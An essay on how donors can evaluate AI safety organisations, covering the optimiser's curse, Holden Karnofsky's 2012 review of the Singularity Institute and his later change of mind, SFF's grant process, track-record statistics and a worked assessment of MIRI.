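Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested that an evaluator could state a set of assumptions and estimate what an extra $1 million would achieve under them. Donors could then use the estimates that matched their own beliefs. This seems the most promising form for an AI safety equivalent of GiveWell, because people who disagree about how hard alignment is are unlikely to accept a single ranking. It would still need staff and funding.

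### Why the top-ranked organisation disappoints

If a donor funds whichever organisation an evaluator ranks first, that organisation will probably be worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. This is called the *optimiser's curse*. An organisation usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the evaluator has overestimated it.

Take 20 organisations whose true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose the errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 3. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 9), or about 3.16. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate averages 1.87 × 3.16, or about 5.9. But real differences account for only a tenth of the variance in the estimates:

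expected true value = estimate × (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

The winner's true value therefore averages only about 0.6.

| Standard deviation of errors | Highest of 20 estimates | True value of that organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 0.6 |

The ranking still helps a little, since an organisation picked at random would average zero. But with the larger errors, the top-ranked organisation is better than the second only about 54% of the time. Comparing 100 organisations instead of 20 doesn't help much either. The highest estimate rises from 5.9 to 7.9, but that organisation's true value rises only from 0.6 to 0.8.

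FutureSearch sorted its proposals by how much a donation would help, so the top estimate, 31 points for ControlAI, is probably too high. Funders can make a similar mistake when they judge past grants. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of its programme, which gives individuals a budget to award as grants. Its example is $143,000 given in 2023 to start the research group Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution, the organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. That grant may have been excellent, but some grant will always look best afterwards, so judging the programme requires the results of all its grants. Coefficient Giving also gave the $160 million in the hope that future research would succeed, so the award can't show that the research has made AI safer.

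Better estimates are the best remedy. Averaging nine independent estimates would cut the error from 3 to 1 and more than double the winner's true value, but it wouldn't remove a mistake all nine evaluators share.

A donor can also correct for the curse by moving each estimate towards the average, and the least certain ones furthest. Suppose a new research group has an estimate of 5 with an error of 3, and an established training programme has an estimate of 2 with an error of 1. The formula reduces the group's estimate to 0.5 and the programme's to 1, so the donor should choose the programme.

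That seems to count against the speculative grants that many AI safety funders favour, but whether it does depends on how much organisations really differ. If the true values of new research groups have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, with the same average, the group's corrected estimate is 2.5, which is easily the higher one. Funders who give heavily to unproven groups are assuming that the best of these groups are far better than the rest. They could test this by recording an estimate for every grant when they make it and checking a few years later how widely the results varied.

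## Can an organisation be judged by its reasoning, record and conduct?

When numerical estimates of impact are so unstable, a donor can instead judge the organisation by how it reasons, what it has got right before and how its people behave. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell and was then running it, assessed the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) this way.

### Karnofsky's review and his change of mind

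When Holden Karnofsky reviewed the Singularity Institute, he said he had to put a lot of weight on its people and how they worked, because the institute wasn't repeating something that had worked elsewhere. LessWrong users discussed this part of his review in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*.

Some of Karnofsky's complaints were about management. The institute lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, 22% of that year's budget of $541,080, and he had seen no satisfactory public account of what happened. Its stated goal was to build a safe AI or develop the theory for one, but its staff seemed to spend most of their time on other work, such as blog posts and rationality training.

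He also doubted their judgement. They seemed to think they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to support this, such as a successful company or a prestigious award. He thought the belief led them to dismiss critics as less rational instead of improving their own arguments. They had set few measurable goals, and no impressive expert had clearly endorsed their views. Peter Thiel supported the institute but seemed to want faster innovation, which fits badly with the view that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default.

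Karnofsky concluded that he would be extremely wary of backing the institute even if he fully accepted its mission and no other group shared it. He said his opinion would improve if, for example, it received on-record endorsements or produced inventions whose value outsiders could recognise.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new director, agreed with most of the criticism of its past management. Where he disagreed with Karnofsky, he admitted that the institute had never clearly answered the point in writing. He had already begun making changes. Three or four people now checked the bank accounts regularly, and the institute had a strategic plan and a donor database. When he first phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

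In September 2016 Karnofsky published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* and a longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. The biggest change was in how he interpreted the institute's lack of endorsements from experts. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that if they didn't support the institute, they probably had strong objections they hadn't bothered to write down. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in AI and heard that their colleagues mostly had no such objections, but were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious.

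Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then made much the same case as the institute. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it attracted a lot of praise, and he didn't find the criticisms convincing. He decided that no existing field had the expertise to settle the question.

His main technical objection also held up poorly. He had argued that developers could build advanced AI as a *tool*, which gives answers as a map service gives directions, instead of as an *agent* that pursues goals. He later noticed that AI researchers weren't making this argument. Progress in reinforcement learning also suggested to him that agents might be easier to build than tools, and AI companies now sell agents.

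| Karnofsky's view in 2012 | How well it held up |
|---|---|
| The institute was badly managed | Well. Its director mostly agreed, and Karnofsky later saw improvement |
| Its staff overestimated what they could build | Well. They never came close to building a safe AI |
| Projects need frequent feedback to succeed | Partly. He still valued feedback in 2016, but had found many successes in philanthropy and science that had little of it |
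| Experts' silence meant that they had good objections | Badly. Most hadn't thought about the question |
| Developers could avoid the danger by building tools | Badly. They built agents |

Karnofsky took experts' silence as evidence about both the organisation and the problem it worked on, which led him to be mostly right about the organisation but wrong about the problem. A donor could sensibly have followed him in refusing to fund the organisation, but would have been wrong to ignore AI risk altogether.

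His criteria also left out what the institute had caused other people to do. He discussed Thiel only as a doubtful endorsement, but two years earlier Yudkowsky had introduced Thiel to DeepMind's founders, which may have mattered more than anything on the institute's list of achievements.

### Why judge advocates over many years?

Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, who had worked at a large foundation, also recommended judging the whole organisation when assessing groups that try to change policy. In a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they advised funders to evaluate advocates over a long period rather than by single campaigns, because the result of one campaign is weak evidence of the advocates' skill.

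Teles and Schmitt compared two American campaigns that had large budgets, broad coalitions and more than a decade of preparation. Health care reform became law in 2010, but a bill to limit carbon emissions never reached the floor of the Senate. They thought the difference might have been mainly luck.

Early progress can mislead funders too. A minor law may let politicians feel they have dealt with a problem, or it may alert opponents before the main fight. Opponents also learn, so a tactic that worked once may stop working, as flooding Congress with phone calls did once everyone was doing it.

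Teles and Schmitt therefore wanted funders to look for strategic capacity, a group's ability to notice when politics is shifting and adapt. Marshall Ganz saw this quality in the farmworkers' union. A funder can check whether a group changed its tactics when they stopped working, whether it attracts talented people and whether policymakers take it seriously. The funder can also ask other groups about it, but rivals may be too harsh and friends too generous. Some apparent faults may be strengths. For example, if young staff keep leaving for more prominent organisations, the group may be training people for the whole movement.

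In a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared politics to a revolver with 20,000 chambers that spins every day. Advocates can keep it loaded but can't control the spin. He would ask a group what it measures to improve its own work, though he worried that this would turn into an audit once donors started looking.

This approach relies heavily on the evaluator's judgement. A later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review disputed the claim that evaluating advocacy is more an art than a science. Experienced insiders can also misjudge something new. Teles and Schmitt themselves give the example of MoveOn, an American campaign group that faced years of scepticism because it relied on small, repeated actions by its members. The problem may be worse in AI safety, where insiders' opinions are often not independent.

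### What reviewers and panels can see

In his yearly reviews, Larks compared each AI safety group's research with its budget and looked at how long its savings would last. This method worked best for groups that published a lot and were open about money. It couldn't account for private advice to AI companies or MIRI's confidential research. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute couldn't share its finances with him because the university had banned it from fundraising. By the end, he had so many conflicts of interest, some of them confidential, that he told readers to assume he might have one with any group he reviewed.

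It is hard to cover the whole field in any depth. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) relied on only about two hours of work per entry, by people who weren't specialists in most of the topics.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz publishes a guide for donors based largely on his work as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* he rates his confidence in each group as high, medium or low, without ranking them, and estimates how much money each could use. He discloses his personal ties, including his seat on the board of the organisation that used to house his top choice, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. But he leaves out groups he considers poor choices, so readers can't tell whether he rejected a missing group or never reviewed it.

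SFF tries to combine several people's judgements. For the main track of its 2026 round, it planned to have six evaluators and to distribute $10 million to $20 million in grants, according to *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Each evaluator estimates how much good an extra dollar to each applicant would do, depending on how much the applicant has already received. Software then uses these estimates to direct the evaluator's budget to wherever the next dollar would do the most good.

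Suppose an evaluator has $300,000 to allocate and thinks group A's first $100,000 would do 5 units of good per dollar and its second $100,000 would do 2. The evaluator's figures for group B are 4 and 3. The software funds A's first $100,000, then B's first, then B's second, so A receives $100,000 and B receives $200,000. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, funders in an earlier round also specified how far to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. An unusual group can therefore get money if one trusted evaluator is enthusiastic about it, even if the others aren't.

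SFF expected each evaluator to spend 30 hours on about 200 applications. Evaluators had to form an opinion on only 50, which left at most 36 minutes for each. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), one evaluator says he thinks he read no application in full. Nobody was responsible for following a group from year to year, and evaluators often lacked information that professional grantmakers had. The evaluator still guessed that the grants achieved more than half as much as a better process could have with the same budget.

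SFF replied that the evaluators could divide the work among themselves, and that a shorter form would attract more careless applications. Mowshowitz, who was in the same round, accepts the specific criticisms in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), but views SFF positively overall.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators often come from the field they judge. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who both lead MIRI, among the evaluators. Such people know a lot about other groups, but they also have friends in the field and strategies of their own to defend.

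Lightcone Commons, a new platform from Oliver Habryka, uses the same method but lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise. It also pays them 2% of the money they direct, so an evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000. This should encourage more careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for winning donors' trust, and donors may take years to find out whether that trust was deserved.

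### How long a track record would have to be

Suppose that each major decision is either right or wrong, and that an organisation with no skill is right half the time. An observer wants at most a 5% chance of mistaking an unskilled organisation for a skilled one, and an 80% chance of recognising a skilled one. If the skilled organisation is right with probability p, the observer needs to see roughly this many independent decisions:

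n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

| How often the skilled organisation is right | Decisions needed | Years needed at two decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | About 620 | 310 |
| 60% | About 150 | 75 |
| 70% | About 37 | 18 |
| 80% | About 15 | 7 or 8 |

The formula is slightly optimistic for small numbers, and an exact calculation for the last row gives 16 to 18 decisions.

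Few alignment organisations make even two major strategic decisions a year, and those decisions are rarely independent. If a funder makes ten grants because it expects very powerful AI by 2028, all ten may fail if the forecast is wrong. People also disagree about which decisions were right, as they still do about RLHF and the grant to OpenAI. The share of successes is also the wrong measure for a funder that practises hits-based giving.

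A short record still has some value. Suppose one organisation in ten is right 80% of the time and the others are right half the time. If an organisation gets its first five decisions right, the chance that it is one of the better organisations rises from 10% to about 54%. If the better organisations are right only 60% of the time, the chance rises to about 22%.

Those figures apply only if the observer picked the organisation before seeing its record. If 20 organisations are all guessing, there is a 47% chance that at least one gets five out of five, and donors will probably hear about that one.

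### What outsiders can check sooner

An organisation can give outsiders more evidence by publishing predictions with dates. If it makes 30 a year, it will have 150 after five years, though some will depend on one another. Predicting events is a different skill from choosing a strategy, but many strategies depend on predictions about what AI companies and governments will do.

Richard Ngo wants more public accountability for people's reasoning and conduct. In *What just happened?* he asks individuals to demand honest public conversations about what went wrong, and to consider people's responses when deciding whom to work for or fund. He doesn't propose a central body to judge people, because he thinks the field has no institution reliable enough.

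Ngo thinks people who make complicated decisions should publicly state their cruxes, the beliefs on which those decisions depend. They should admit when one of these beliefs proves false and say when they start relying on different ones. For example, if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic should not advance AI capabilities, its employees and others could have responded more easily when it began to do so. Ngo prefers statements from individuals because everyone can too easily avoid responsibility for a joint one.

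Ngo also wants influential people to write honest accounts of their mistakes. He gives Paul Christiano some credit for his retrospective on RLHF but finds it defensive. He says most other influential people, including Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, haven't written one. Karnofsky's 2016 account was unusually frank about how his views had changed, but he wrote it before the grant to OpenAI.

Ngo's post contains a small example of a public correction. He had accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back a paper on how AI improves with scale, but marked the claim as retracted after he saw more evidence.

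Ngo treats willingness to give up money, prestige or power as evidence of integrity, and criticism of powerful people as stronger evidence, at least when few others are speaking up. He gives much less weight to charitable donations or veganism. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud in 2023, was a vegan and a major donor to effective altruism.

But an organisation can also make a show of integrity by falsely claiming to have shown restraint, confessing to trivial mistakes, or attacking a company that its donors already dislike. Ngo admits that he is recommending integrity after gaining money and prestige from working at OpenAI, and says this should make people more sceptical of both him and his advice.

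Donors should therefore give most weight to evidence that is hard to fake. Apologising is easy, but an organisation has something to lose when it publishes a failed forecast or turns down a large grant. What it did before outsiders were watching is also useful evidence. Muehlhauser's changes at the Singularity Institute are better evidence because he began them before Karnofsky's review came out.

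Another good sign is that a plan would do no harm if it failed, and an outsider can look for this before knowing whether the plan will work. Most training programmes meet this standard, but plans to gain influence by helping an AI company usually don't.

Animal Charity Evaluators' *Evaluation Criteria* describes a system, already in use, that includes some of these checks. The organisation's staff ask each charity what it would do if its income rose, fell or stayed the same, and look at how its leaders decide which programmes to start, expand or cut. They record major, minor or no concerns about the leaders' strategic decisions. They rate the strength of a charity's theory of change separately from their uncertainty about that rating, so that readers can distinguish a plausible plan with little evidence from a well-tested one. They acknowledge that the ratings are partly subjective, since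 one person is mainly responsible for evaluating each charity.

### A short assessment, applied to MIRI

A donor could combine these methods as follows.

1. Decide what the assessment is for. Judge the cause separately from the organisation, and judge past choices on what people knew at the time.
2. Identify the organisation's main bet and the belief it depends on. Ask what would change the plan, and what the organisation would cut if it lost half its income.
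3. List the past decisions and predictions that someone can already score, including any harm the organisation caused through other people. Count decisions that depended on the same belief as one.
4. Look for a mistake it admitted at some cost, a criticism it acted on, and money or influence it gave up.
5. Work out what would happen if the plan failed or only half succeeded.
6. Talk separately to someone who likes the organisation and someone who doesn't. Then write down the verdict, the date and how confident you are.

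The table applies this to MIRI for a donor deciding at the end of 2026 whether to support its campaign for a halt to AI development. It uses only the published record, so it leaves out the private conversations.

| What to check | MIRI's record | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cruxes | In 2013 it had never written up many of its strategic arguments. In 2024 it explained why it was turning from research to policy | Much better than it was |
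| Dated predictions | Its best-known claim, that alignment will take decades or longer, is hard to test soon. Ngo thinks AI has advanced more gradually than Yudkowsky predicted | Weak |
| Admitted mistakes | It said in 2020 that its main research had largely failed. Ngo has seen no full account from Yudkowsky of his effect on the field | Good on research, weak on side effects |
| Response to criticism | It accepted much of Karnofsky's review, and he later confirmed that it had improved | Good |
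| Harmless failure | Its research failed without obvious harm. A failed campaign could damage the credibility of other groups that want a pause | Mixed |
| Giving up money or influence | It kept research confidential, and so gave up public credit, partly to avoid helping others build more capable AI | Good, though outsiders can't tell how valuable the research was |

MIRI has made about five major changes of direction since 2000, too few to show much about its skill. Its conduct is more informative. It has repeatedly abandoned plans it no longer believed in, even when that meant admitting that years of work had failed. A donor can therefore be fairly confident that MIRI is sincere and will change course again if it loses faith in its campaign.

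There is much less reason to rely on MIRI's forecasts. The decision should therefore depend mainly on whether the donor thinks governments might agree to a halt, which MIRI considers very unlikely. Before giving, the donor could ask MIRI to publish how many legislators it expects to support a halt by the end of 2027, and what it would do differently if far fewer did.
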